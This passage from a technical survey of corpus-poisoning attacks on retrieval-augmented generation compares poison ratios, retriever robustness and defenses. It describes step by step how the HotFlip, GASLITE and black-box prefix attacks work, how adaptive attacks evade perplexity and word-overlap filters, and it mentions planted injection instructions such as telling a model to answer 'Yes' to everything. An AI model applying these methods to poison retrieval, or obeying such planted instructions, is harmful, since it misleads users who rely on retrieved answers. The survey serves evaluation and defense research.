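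RAGuard's poisoning ratios of 5% to 30% are instead relative to a small constructed dataset. Kumar and colleagues built 1,000 records from Natural Questions, each pairing a query with a genuine passage, and produced a poisoned rewrite of the passage for 300 of them. Those 300 passages would be 0.011% of the full collection. Their main experiments also placed at most one poisoned passage in any query's top results, so even the 30% setting is mild for any single query. With an ordinary dense retriever, attack success was 10.1% at a ratio of 10% and 2.9% at 20%. They attribute this odd pattern to small samples, since each setting had only 33 to 190 queries open to attack.

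Researchers also differ on whether the denominator includes the poison. Qian divides by the size of the corpus before the attack, while Sung and colleagues divide by its size afterwards. The choice makes no practical difference at 0.10%, but Qian's method would raise the 22.45% for SciFact, at the other end of the table, to 28.9%.

### Poison for one query and poison for all of them

Sung and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the number of poisoned passages per query from the poisoned share of the corpus. For each test query in SciFact and NFCorpus, they wrote five passages, each containing the whole query followed by an instruction from a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks.

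In the isolated-target test, the searched corpus contained the clean passages plus the five poisoned passages written for the current query. In the multi-target test, it contained the poisoned passages for every query at once. Between the two tests, the poison-to-corpus ratio rose from 0.10% to 22.45% on SciFact and from 0.14% to 30.77% on NFCorpus, while the number of poisoned passages aimed at each query stayed at five.

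The experiments tested BM25, an older vector method called latent semantic analysis (LSA), and a hybrid that merges the two rankings. In the isolated test, target exposure and any-poison exposure are the same because the corpus contains no poison aimed at other queries.

| Dataset and retriever | nDCG@10: clean | isolated | multi | Target exposure: isolated | multi | Any-poison exposure: multi | Poison in top 10: isolated | multi |
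|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 0.188 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.00 | 6.22 |
| SciFact, LSA | 0.295 | 0.119 | 0.085 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.97 | 7.16 |
| SciFact, hybrid | 0.465 | 0.183 | 0.138 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.00 | 6.34 |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 0.153 | 87.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 4.28 | 5.49 |
| NFCorpus, LSA | 0.221 | 0.131 | 0.091 | 82.4% | 80.5% | 96.6% | 3.64 | 7.23 |
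| NFCorpus, hybrid | 0.267 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 91.0% | 100% | 100% | 4.22 | 6.22 |

On SciFact with BM25, the five poisoned passages aimed at the query lowered nDCG@10 by 0.407. Adding the other 1,495 raised poison's share of the corpus about 230-fold but lowered nDCG@10 by only another 0.067.

The extra loss comes from cross-target interference, in which poison written for one query appears in the results for another. Only five passages in the corpus target any given query, so if the top ten contains 7.23 poisoned passages on average, at least two of them on average were written for other queries. For LSA on NFCorpus, any-poison exposure is 16 percentage points higher than target exposure, a difference of about 52 of the 323 queries. The only poisoned passages in the top ten for those queries were written for other queries, so a researcher who tracked only target exposure would have counted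 them as safe.

Interference is probably strong here because the queries in each collection cover related scientific or medical subjects and the passages share a small set of appended instructions. LSA was the most affected, and Sung and colleagues also found that appended text changes its rankings more than BM25's. Poison for a hundred unrelated questions would presumably interfere much less in a collection of millions, even if all of it were in one index.

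Interference also pushes relevant passages out of the top ten. With BM25 on SciFact, 74% of queries had a relevant passage there in the isolated test, but only 55% did in the multi-target test. The multi-target attack would therefore harm a RAG system that used all ten passages much more than the small extra fall in nDCG suggests.

For BM25 on NFCorpus, target exposure rose from 87.6% to 97.2% when the other queries' poison was present, which is hard to explain. Sung and colleagues say they kept BM25's word statistics fixed. If so, extra passages could push a query's own poison down the list but never raise it. They don't discuss the rise, which may reflect some other difference between the two set-ups.

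### Why 0.10% is enough

If a search system drew ten passages at random from SciFact's 5,183 plus five poisoned ones, at least one poisoned passage would turn up in about 1% of draws. The isolated test found poison in the results for every query. A retriever ranks passages instead of sampling them, so a poisoned passage p gets into the top k for query q whenever

(number of passages that score higher than p for q) < k

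Corpus size affects whether the poison reaches the top ten only if the corpus contains passages that outscore it. SciFact has about 1.1 relevant passages per query, so the tenth-ranked passage is usually irrelevant, and a poisoned passage that repeats the whole query can easily outscore it. NFCorpus queries are very short and have 38 relevant passages on average, so more clean passages can match a query fully. This is probably why the poison missed the top ten for some NFCorpus queries.

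When Sung and colleagues reduced the budget to one poisoned passage per query, or 0.019% of SciFact, the hybrid retriever still returned it for every query. Larger budgets worsened the ranking of the other passages. Hybrid nDCG@10 fell from 0.465 to 0.328 with one poisoned passage, to 0.232 with three and to 0.183 with five. The hit rate doesn't reflect this difference because it was 100% at all three budgets.

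### When the budget equals k

If an attacker adds B passages for a query and the system returns k, at most min(B, k) of the returned passages can be poisoned. Many experiments set both B and k to five, following Zou and colleagues. In their test on Natural Questions, 96% of the added passages reached the top five, so an average of 4.8 of the five returned passages were poisoned. The poisoned passages therefore made up almost everything the language model read, even though they were a tiny fraction of the corpus.

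This is a severe test for some defenses. A defense that takes a vote among the passages has almost no clean ones to count. A filter that removes all five poisoned passages leaves the model with no passages unless the system also fetches replacements. If the same system returned ten passages, at least five would be clean, giving these defenses evidence to use. The attack would be weaker even though the attacker's budget and the poison-to-corpus ratio hadn't changed.

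Filling the list helps an attacker but isn't essential. Chen, Wei and colleagues kept k at five and varied the number of poisoned passages per question. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the attacker's claim and omitted the correct one, and averaged the results over an undefended system and eight defenses, on two datasets with three language models. The attack succeeded 52.8% of the time with two poisoned passages, 58.8% with three, 60.4% with four and 64.7% with five. The success rate with two passages was therefore about four-fifths of the rate with five.

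Attackers also compete with each other for the k places. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated several attackers promoting different false answers to the same question. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 84.2% of the time alone and 12.3% of the time against rivals, mostly because the rivals' passages kept its own out of the results. GASLITE, which is better at getting its passages retrieved, fell only from 87.2% to 57.7%. So a higher poison ratio can go with a lower success rate for each attacker, although the user may still get another attacker's false answer.

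### Larger and smaller collections

To measure the effect of corpus size alone, researchers have to keep the attack constant while they change the collection. Qian came close, using one poisoned passage for each of 3,452 Natural Questions queries in collections of 100,000 to 21 million passages.

| Clean passages | Poison ratio | Poison hit rate at 10 | Answer attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
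| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

As the collection grew 210-fold, the hit rate fell by 12.2 percentage points, or about five points for every tenfold increase, and answer attack success fell by 18.3 points. Qian suggests that good passages dilute the poison's influence on the answer even when the retriever returns the poison.

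These figures probably understate how much a larger collection can help. The 361,000-passage collection already included about 109,000 passages from a retriever's training data, among them "hard negatives", which resemble a question without answering it. Many of the strongest competitors may therefore have been there from the start. The larger collections added millions of sampled Wikipedia passages, mostly on other subjects. For the three largest collections, Qian measured success on 1,500 of the queries, which leaves a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points either way. The overall decline is clear, but the change from 5 million to 10 million passages is within that margin.

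Evidence from protein design supports the idea that genuine records that closely match a request hinder poisoning more than the sheer size of the database does. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) reports an attack on a system that retrieves records from a database of 712,248 entries. The test requests followed the same standard template as many genuine records, which made those records unusually close matches. Rephrasing the requests as free text raised the share that retrieved a targeted poisoned record from 58% to 97%, with the database unchanged. In a separate test, the share also rose steadily as the researchers removed genuine records.

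Small collections make attacks look stronger for the same reason. In Lu and colleagues' index for Natural Questions, each question had little more than one relevant clean passage, so any longer list of results had to include passages about other questions. Their attack succeeded for 86% to 91% of those questions, compared with 74% to 80% on HotpotQA (200 clean passages) and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO (9,139 clean passages). This order fits the expected effect of corpus size, but the questions also differ, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to size. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the results as representative of retrieval over the full collections.

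A small collection also raises clean scores, which can hide the harm a defense does to retrieval quality. Suppose a defense mistakenly lowers a relevant passage's similarity score from 0.80 to 0.75. In a small pool where the next-best passage scores 0.70, the relevant passage stays first and clean quality doesn't change. In the full collection, twelve other passages might score between 0.75 and 0.80. The relevant passage would then drop from first to 13th, and recall@10 would fall from 1 to 0 if the query had no other relevant passage.

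How researchers choose the pool can matter more than its size. If the 50 clean passages are the 50 best matches in the full collection, the undefended top five will be the same as in a full search, and the pool is a fair test of a defense that only reorders candidates. If they are a random sample, hardly any of them will match the query well enough to outrank the poison. If researchers add the relevant passage to the pool by hand, they remove the cases where the retriever would have failed to find it. *ProGRank* describes its evaluation as limited to controlled pools and leaves larger searches to future work.

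Pool size also changes what a hit rate means. With five poisoned passages among 55, a random ranking would put poison in the top five for 39% of queries. At k = 50, poison stays out of the results only if all 50 clean passages outrank all five poisoned ones. *ProGRank* reports a defended hit rate of about 30% at that depth on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, so the defense ranked all five poisoned passages last for about 70% of queries. Keeping poison out of the top 50 would be much easier in a collection of millions.

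### What a paper needs to report

A poison rate of 1% could mean about 27,000 passages in Natural Questions, 52 in SciFact or a single passage in a pool of 100. To make their ratios interpretable, Sung and colleagues recommend reporting the number of poisoned passages per target query, the number of target queries, the share of the corpus and any-poison exposure. The other experiments suggest several additions:

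- the number of clean passages in the index, and how the researchers chose them;
- whether the poison for different queries was in the index at the same time;
- whether the ratio's denominator includes the poison;
- the value of k, and the average number of poisoned passages in the top k;
- the average number of relevant passages per query;
- clean quality on the same index, with the defense off and on.

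Most of these are counts researchers already have. The average number of poisoned passages in the top k is especially useful because it shows how much room the attack left for genuine evidence.

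## How strong are the attacks that defenses are tested against?

Five poisoned passages can do almost no damage or a great deal, depending on how much computation the attacker spends on them and how much the attacker knows. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' main experiments on Natural Questions, a standard attack on the retriever multilingual E5, with no defense, got poisoned passages into the results for only 18% of queries. When they ran the same attack about three times as long, on a smaller set of queries, it succeeded for 90%.

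### Four kinds of attack

HotFlip, the method behind most gradient-optimized attacks, works by swapping tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads. The version Zhong and colleagues used has four steps:

1. Start with 50 tokens from a random passage.
2. Pick one token at random, and use the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacements would most increase the passage's similarity to the target queries.
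3. Try the 100 most promising replacements and measure the actual similarity for each.
4. Keep the best one if it improves the passage, then return to step 2. Stop after 5,000 iterations.

The attacker needs the retriever's weights to compute the gradients.

An attacker can copy the query into the passage without access to the retriever, as in the earlier example about cooked rice, but has to know or guess the query's wording.

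A fluent rewrite makes the same claim in ordinary prose, such as "Leftover rice stays good in the refrigerator for three weeks". Pathmanathan and colleagues built such an attack, AdvRAGgen, by training a language model to rewrite documents. The training rewards rewrites that preserve the document's content and are similar to the query, and penalizes those that copy the query's wording. The attacker needs the query and some retriever to score the drafts.

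In a transfer attack, the attacker makes passages with one model and uses them against another, which requires access only to the first.

The next table gives the poison hit rates that Pathmanathan and colleagues measured on Natural Questions without a defense.

| Retriever | HotFlip | Query copied | Fluent rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 87% | 78% | 91% |
| ANCE | 61% | 68% | 79% |
| Multilingual E5 | 18% | 73% | 81% |
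| GTE Large | 10% | 63% | 70% |

Someone who saw only the HotFlip column would think the last two retrievers were fairly safe.

### How effort changes the verdict

The low HotFlip figures for multilingual E5 and GTE Large come partly from stopping early. Pathmanathan and colleagues had many combinations to test, so they limited the attack to 30 iterations with 30 candidate tokens each. That allows at most 900 trial replacements, compared with 500,000 under Zhong and colleagues' settings. (Zhong and colleagues also had a harder task, since their passages had to work for queries they hadn't seen.) A follow-up test on multilingual E5 varied the number of iterations:

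| Iterations | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison hit rate, no defense | 16% | 50% | 50% | 78% | 82% | 88% | 88% | 90% |

The weak attack made the defenses look less useful here than they were. RAGPart and RAGMask kept the hit rate at 6% or below at every setting, so they blocked far more of the strong poison than the main experiments could show. A weak attack could just as easily make another defense look effective when a stronger attack would defeat it.

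Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran Zhong and colleagues' code and got broadly similar results for most retrievers. With 50 passages on Natural Questions, the hit rate on ANCE was 34.5%, against 34.3% in the original. The main exception was Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO.

| Passages added against Contriever-MS | Original hit rate at 20 | Rerun |
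|---|---|---|
| 1, Natural Questions | 0.5% | 48.4% |
| 10, Natural Questions | 52.5% | 84.0% |
| 50, Natural Questions | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| 50, MS MARCO | 34.9% | 95.3% |

Li and colleagues suspect that the 0.5% is a typo, but the original researchers had not replied to their email. A single typo wouldn't explain the other gaps, though. Anyone who relied on the original figures would have thought Contriever-MS much safer than it is.

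They also cut the time needed to make one passage from about four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. Part of the gain came from aiming at the average of the query vectors instead of at each query separately. This gives the same score, because the average of several dot products equals the dot product with the average:

(1/n) × [E_Q(q₁) · E_P(p) + … + E_Q(q_n) · E_P(p)] = q̄ · E_P(p)

where q̄ is the average of the n query vectors.

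A faster attack lets researchers run more iterations and more repeats, and both seem worthwhile. Raising the limit from 5,000 iterations to as many as 20,000 generally strengthened the attack on Contriever-MS, especially when it used only one passage. Results with a single passage also varied widely between runs. Over five runs of the faster version on Natural Questions, the hit rate for one passage against Contriever-MS averaged 44.6% with a standard deviation of 21.2 points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.4 points for 50 passages.

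A better search method can matter as much as a longer search. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, introduced an attack called GASLITE that changes several tokens per iteration and uses more accurate gradient estimates. It also checks that the optimized tokens stay the same when they are written out as text and read back in by the retriever. In earlier methods, the text could split into different tokens, and the passage could lose much of its similarity to the query. An attacker can publish only text, so a test that feeds tokens directly to the retriever may overstate the danger.

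Ben-Tov and Sharif added one passage for each of 50 known MS MARCO queries. Each passage began with a fixed toxic statement, followed by up to 100 tokens chosen by the attack. These are the poison hit rates at 10 for three of the nine retrievers they tested:

| Retriever | Query copied | HotFlip | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 59% | 35% | 100% |
| Contriever | 96% | 49% | 100% |
| ANCE | 31% | 100% | 100% |

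GASLITE's passage ranked first for every query on all nine retrievers. The two older attacks are unreliable substitutes, and which one is stronger depends on the retriever.

### Known, partly known and unseen queries

Zou and colleagues' attacker knows the exact question, while Zhong and colleagues' attacker targets questions that nobody has asked yet. Hit rates from the two settings measure very different abilities. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE on MS MARCO with three levels of knowledge:

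| What the attacker knows | Passages added | Poison hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | 100% on all nine retrievers |
| The subject, and half of the queries about it | 10 | Over 50% on average for six of the nine |
| 25,000 queries on all subjects | 100 | 5–20% for most retrievers |

The last two rows show success only on queries the attacker hadn't seen. The hit rate falls sharply from top to bottom even though the budget grows a hundredfold. The middle setting, where the attacker might target questions about Harry Potter, is probably closest to what a spammer or propagandist would do.

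The type of query an attack targets also affects which defenses can detect it. A word-overlap filter is suited to detecting passages written for one known query, while a cap on vector length is suited to passages meant for many unseen queries. Success against one kind of passage is therefore weak evidence of success against the other.

An attacker may also know roughly what someone will ask but not the exact words. Sung and colleagues tested this by putting only two or four randomly chosen query terms into each poisoned passage, after excluding common words. They used five passages per query and their hybrid retriever.

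| Queries | Average usable terms | Terms known | Share of terms revealed | Target exposure at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, long queries | 10.6 | 2 | 19.9% | 39.5% |
| SciFact, long queries | 10.6 | 4 | 39.7% | 89.5% |
| NFCorpus, all queries | 2.5 | 2 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| NFCorpus, all queries | 2.5 | 4 | 97.4% | 90.1% |

The high NFCorpus figures are weak evidence about attackers with partial knowledge, because two terms reveal the entire query in 57.6% of cases. The 162 long SciFact queries, which have at least eight usable terms, are a better test. Knowing four terms out of ten or eleven was nearly as effective as knowing the full query, which gave 100% exposure. However, the hybrid retriever relies partly on matching words, so a modern dense retriever might respond differently.

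Some attacks don't need any queries. Li and colleagues used passages from the collection in place of training queries and optimized each poisoned passage toward the average vector of a cluster of them. They tested this on FiQA and on ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments. They added poisoned passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, which is about one passage for ArguAna and six for FiQA. With both Contriever and Contriever-MS, a poisoned passage then appeared in the top 20 results for over 80% of queries. The attack had very little effect on three of the other five retrievers. ArguAna may be an unusually easy case because its queries are themselves full arguments, so its passages are good substitutes for them.

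### Attacks without the retriever's weights

Gradient-optimized poison seldom works on a model other than the one it was made for. Li and colleagues took passages optimized against each of seven retrievers and tried them on the other six, and most hit rates were 0.0%. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* repeated the test with eight newer and older retrievers, three datasets and 50 passages, and every hit rate was below 1%. That includes attacks on Contriever, which returned poison for 89% to 99.5% of queries when the attacker had its weights. But the test didn't cover attackers who first train a copy of the target model and then optimize against the copy, which could work much better.

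An attacker may not need the weights if the model's owner sells access to it. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, assumed only that the attacker knows the query and can pay to turn texts into vectors with the target model. Their attack looks for a short prefix that will get any malicious text retrieved:

1. Draw 5,000 random strings of ten tokens and put each one in front of the malicious text.
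2. Ask the model for the resulting vectors, and keep the 20% of strings that bring the text closest to the query.
3. Draw the next 5,000 strings, favoring the tokens that were common among the ones kept.
4. Repeat for 30 rounds and use the best string found.

The attack takes up to 150,000 requests, which cost about $0.21 per query with one of OpenAI's models. Chang and colleagues tested it on 11 BEIR datasets, with 100 queries each and one poisoned passage per query. The malicious text was an instruction to the language model to answer "Yes" to everything. It was unrelated to the queries and never reached the top five without a prefix. With a prefix of five to ten tokens, it reached the top five for nearly every query on seven datasets. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, but prefixes of around 15 tokens typically succeeded for more than 80% of queries.

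The attack's success depended on how similar the fifth-ranked clean passage was to the query, since the poisoned passage has to beat it to enter the top five. On MS MARCO, the clean passage's similarity averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 when it failed. The size of the collection made no visible difference, which fits the earlier evidence that clean passages close to the query protect it better than a large number of passages does.

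These prefixes also transferred better than HotFlip passages. On FiQA, prefixes made with OpenAI's model reached the top five for 74% of queries on average across eight models, including OpenAI's own. Prefixes made with the other seven models succeeded on OpenAI's at most 30% of the time. The result for every pair of models is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each pair was tested on only about ten queries, so the individual figures are very rough.

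One likely reason for the contrast is that Chang and colleagues targeted a single known query, while the HotFlip passages had to serve whole clusters of unseen ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues also targeted known queries, and the fluent rewrites they made using Contriever had hit rates of 70% to 81% on the other three retrievers. Perhaps poison transfers when it is close to the query in meaning, because different models represent meaning in broadly compatible ways, and fails to transfer when it exploits the quirks of one model. Either way, the sub-1% results don't justify relying on keeping the choice of retriever secret.

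### Chunking and reranking

Most experiments index each poisoned passage whole and send the top results directly to the language model. Many working systems instead cut documents into smaller chunks before indexing. They then use a reranker, a second model that processes the query and each candidate together, to select which chunks to send to the language model.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these steps can stop attacks that work well in simpler tests. The table shows answer attack success on Natural Questions with GPT-4o. Joint-GCG uses gradients to optimize text against both the retriever and the language model, and CRCP is Nie and colleagues' own attack.

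| Attack | Retriever only | Chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, query copied | 88% | 13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% |

Chunking can separate the part of a document that gets it retrieved from the part that gives the false answer. With chunks of 128 characters, or roughly 20 words, the best chunk from a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the query. CRCP makes each chunk state the false answer by itself, and its best chunk typically kept 81% of the similarity. It also optimizes the text for both a retriever and a reranker, over several chunk sizes. A version optimized only for retrieval succeeded 14% of the time. The attacker doesn't need the system's exact chunk size or its models' weights. Nie and colleagues mainly assume an attacker who has open models from the same families as the ones in use, but they also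 describe a weaker attacker who can only get scores from the reranker. When they had no matching reranker to optimize against, they found that one trained on MS MARCO was sufficient.

The drop for PoisonedRAG is surprisingly large. In Zou and colleagues' design, each passage consists of a question and about 30 more words, which should usually fit in a single 512-character chunk, the largest size in the experiments. A reranker also ought to favor a passage that repeats the question and then answers it. The 13% may therefore depend heavily on this set-up.

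Even so, the pipeline affects how much credit a defense deserves. If chunking and reranking already reduce an attack's success rate to 13%, a defense added on top can lower it by at most 13 points. A test without those steps may overstate the defense's benefit by including attacks that the operator's reranker would have stopped anyway. Attacks that survive the pipeline are more useful for testing defenses. Nie and colleagues ran CRCP against four existing defenses that act mainly after retrieval, and it still succeeded 65% to 86% of the time across four language models and three datasets.

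### Why a defense needs an adaptive attack

An adaptive attacker knows which sign of manipulation the defense looks for and writes passages without it, sometimes with very little effort. Sung and colleagues call their word-overlap filter an "attack-matched rule" and caution that its complete success against full-query poison doesn't make it a good general detector. When the attacker used only four of the query's terms, the filter reduced target exposure on SciFact only from 94.0% to 78.0%. On NFCorpus, exposure with the filter on was only 22.3%, probably because four terms usually make up the whole query there.

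The operator can respond by lowering the filter's threshold from 95% of the query's words to 40%. This brought exposure on SciFact down to 5.3%, but clean nDCG@10 fell from 0.440 to 0.082. A small change by the attacker thus turned a defense that did little harm to retrieval quality into one that removes most of it, and a test using only full-query poison would have missed this.

Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, have a similar weakness. On Natural Questions, Pathmanathan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 143 for unpoisoned documents and 989 for HotFlip poison made against Contriever. Poisoned documents with the query copied in scored 119 and fluent rewrites scored 74, so both looked more natural than the unpoisoned documents. A filter that catches the HotFlip poison would let them through.

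Gradient attacks can adapt too. Ben-Tov and Sharif set a perplexity filter just high enough to accept every genuine passage, and it was effective against ordinary GASLITE poison. They then changed the quantity that the attack maximizes to, in simplified form,

(similarity to the target queries) − λ × (perplexity)

where λ controls how much the attacker cares about evading the filter. The new passages kept most of their success with the filter on. Simply shortening the optimized string from 100 tokens to 10 also worked. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that adaptive variants could bypass a filter on vector length as well.

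Defenses need to be tested against adaptive attacks, even when there are reasons to think such attacks would be difficult. RAGPart averages the vectors of a document's fragments, and Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that a poisoned fragment could dominate the average only with an unusually long vector, which would be hard to produce and easy to spot. But long vectors are easy to produce on Contriever, one of the retrievers they used. Li and colleagues found that the vectors of optimized passages had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. An attacker could also spread the poison across all the fragments so that none of them has to dominate. Pathmanathan and colleagues did test HotFlip tokens scattered through the document, and RAGPart performed well, but the attack didn't optimize those tokens against the averaged vectors.

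An adaptive attack can also fail because it's badly optimized, as HotFlip did on multilingual E5 after 30 iterations. Researchers should report how well the attack works with the defense off and, where they can, compare it with the best possible attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif estimated how well the best attack could do by adding the ideal vector, the average of the target queries' vectors, directly to the index without finding text that produces it. With ten passages per subject, GASLITE achieved most of the success of these ideal vectors.

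The same method could test Zhong and colleagues' cap on vector length. If the cap is c, the allowed vector with the highest average similarity to the target queries is

v = c × q̄ / ‖q̄‖

where ‖q̄‖ is the length of q̄. Researchers could add v to the index and count how often it reaches the top k. A high count wouldn't prove that an attack exists, because there may be no text with that vector. A low count would be better evidence for the cap than the failure of any one attack, though still not proof, since the vector with the highest average similarity isn't always the one that reaches the top k most often.

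## Do retrievers that resist poison search less well?

There is a simple argument that resisting poison must make a retriever search less well. Retrievers rank passages highly for features that relevant passages tend to have, such as discussing the query's subject or using its words, and attackers give poison the same features. Reducing the weight on those features pushes down both poison and relevant passages. Making a retriever better at recognizing relevance should also make it rank well-made poison higher. The word-overlap filter that Sung and colleagues tested fits this pattern, since a threshold low enough to catch partial copies of the query also cut clean nDCG@10 on SciFact to 0.082.

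The argument depends on the poison resembling relevant passages. Passages that copy the query or make a false claim in fluent prose do resemble them. HotFlip's gibberish looks nothing like a relevant passage, and it ranks highly only because the model scores it wrongly. Developers might be able to correct that error without affecting relevant passages, in which case resistance would not make search worse. The broadest comparison of retrievers used gibberish, so it tested the case where the argument is weakest.

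### Eight retrievers under one attack

That comparison comes from *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, which measured retrieval quality without poisoning and robustness to white-box poisoning for eight dense retrievers. Contriever and BGE-M3 are encoder models with 110 million and 561 million parameters. The other six use large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are for general use, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed had extra training for queries that require some reasoning to match to a passage.

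The researchers used HotFlip to optimize 50 passages against each retriever, then tested queries the attack hadn't used. The hit rates below are averages over five runs.

| Retriever | NQ: clean nDCG@10 | NQ: poison hit rate at 20 | MS MARCO: clean nDCG@10 | MS MARCO: poison hit rate at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq | 0.704 | 14.8% | 0.449 | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.668 | 0.0% | 0.460 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 | 0.649 | 5.2% | 0.437 | 0.3% |
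| ReasonEmbed | 0.607 | 11.9% | 0.323 | 10.1% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.606 | 21.2% | 0.384 | 6.1% |
| DIVER | 0.542 | 20.7% | 0.314 | 8.4% |
| ReasonIR | 0.526 | 3.8% | 0.322 | 0.1% |
| Contriever | 0.498 | 94.8% | 0.407 | 89.3% |

GTE had the best clean score on MS MARCO and the second best on Natural Questions, and it returned no poison on either. Contriever had the worst clean score on Natural Questions and by far the highest hit rate on both datasets. Among the other retrievers, clean score and hit rate were only loosely related. ReasonIR's clean score on Natural Questions was almost as low as Contriever's, but it returned poison for only 3.8% of queries. On HotpotQA, Linq and Qwen3 had nearly identical clean scores (0.764 and 0.768) but very different hit rates (43.8% and 11.0%).

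A rank correlation summarizes how closely the two orderings agree. If d is the difference between a retriever's rank on clean quality and its rank on hit rate, and n is the number of retrievers, then Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For Natural Questions, the squared differences add up to 122, so ρ = 1 − 732/504 = −0.45. The correlation is −0.40 on MS MARCO and −0.14 on HotpotQA. The negative correlations mean that better retrievers tended to return less poison, the opposite of what the argument implies.

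Eight retrievers are too few to establish that tendency, though. If quality and resistance were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as the one on Natural Questions would turn up about a quarter of the time. A rough 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.9 to +0.4. Leaving out Contriever weakens the correlation on Natural Questions to −0.18 but strengthens the one on MS MARCO to −0.54. The models also aren't fully independent, since ReasonEmbed is built on Qwen3.

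The results are better evidence against a strong trade-off. If better search reliably made retrievers more vulnerable to this attack, the correlation would be close to +1, which is well outside the interval. GTE also has excellent search, and no poison succeeded against it. If that result reflects real resistance and not an attack that failed to optimize, it refutes the claim that a retriever can never both search well and resist poison.

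### Model size and the search for GTE's secret

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences that come from having different developers. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* ran the same attack on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, the attack's hit rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest. It also fell on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions the 4-billion-parameter model resisted the attack slightly better than the largest. Larger Qwen3 models also search better, so quality and resistance mostly improved together, though this comparison covers only three sizes of one family.

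The researchers then looked for the source of GTE's resistance. One clue was that, among the seven retrievers other than Contriever, the poison hit rate on MS MARCO tended to rise with the average similarity between random pairs of passage vectors (correlation 0.91).

There's a geometric reason to expect some connection. Suppose all vectors have length 1. The highest average similarity that any single vector can have with n queries is ‖q̄‖, the length of the queries' average vector, and

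‖q̄‖² = (1/n²) × (sum of q_i · q_j over all pairs i, j)

which is the average similarity between the queries themselves. If that average is 0.80, one poisoned vector could have an average similarity of 0.89 with every query. If it is 0.14, the limit is 0.37. Tight packing also raises the scores of clean passages, however, so it doesn't guarantee that the poison will outrank them.

To test whether spreading the vectors out would improve robustness, the researchers fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model with a penalty for similar passage vectors. On FiQA, the average similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139 and clean nDCG@10 stayed at 0.355. But the model didn't become consistently more robust. The test they describe used queries altered with typos, synonyms and similar changes, so the effect on poisoned passages is still unclear.

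They also tried copying a feature of GTE's design. In most large language models, each token's representation depends only on the tokens before it, while in GTE it also depends on the tokens after it. Converting the small Qwen3 model to work this way and fine-tuning it on MS MARCO brought no consistent gain either, though the change may need much more training to help.

GTE's developers haven't published its training data, objectives or optimization choices, so outsiders can't tell why HotFlip failed against it. Perhaps the training data included many garbled passages labeled as irrelevant, which could protect GTE from HotFlip but leave it open to fluent poison. Or HotFlip's gradient search might work badly on this model, as it did on multilingual E5 when researchers stopped it early. Adding the ideal poisoned vectors directly to GTE's index, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did for other retrievers,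 would help distinguish these explanations. If those vectors reached the top 20 for many queries, a better optimizer might succeed.

### Why Contriever is a misleading baseline

Contriever's extreme hit rate has a more specific explanation. It was the only retriever of the eight to use the dot product, which depends on the length of the passage vector:

E_Q(q) · E_P(p) = ‖E_Q(q)‖ × ‖E_P(p)‖ × cos θ

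where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The other seven used cosine similarity, which is cos θ alone, so a longer vector gains nothing.

The poisoned passages that Li and colleagues made for Contriever had vectors about five times as long as normal ones, so one with a cosine of 0.16 could match the score of a normal passage with a cosine of 0.80. Dragon+, a newer retriever that also uses the dot product, was much harder to exploit this way. Its poisoned vectors were only 8% longer than normal, so a poisoned passage would need a cosine of 0.74 to match that score. The dot product therefore lets attackers gain from longer vectors, but how much they can gain depends on the model's training.

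The name "Contriever" also covers more than one model. The eight-retriever comparison used Contriever-MS, while Zhong and colleagues' best-known results are for the original.

Contriever was not an outlier under a different attack. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) tested five retrievers using cosine similarity and attacked one known query at a time. The attack starts with a 256-character string of punctuation and tries 50,000 single-character changes, keeping those that bring the string closer to the query. It rejects any string that contains a query word of three or more letters. It needs only the retriever's similarity scores, not its weights. The table shows how often the final string outscored every passage labeled relevant, using 256 queries per dataset.

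| Retriever | SciFact | FiQA | NFCorpus | ArguAna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 97.7% | 91.7% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Contriever | 95.6% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 75.9% |
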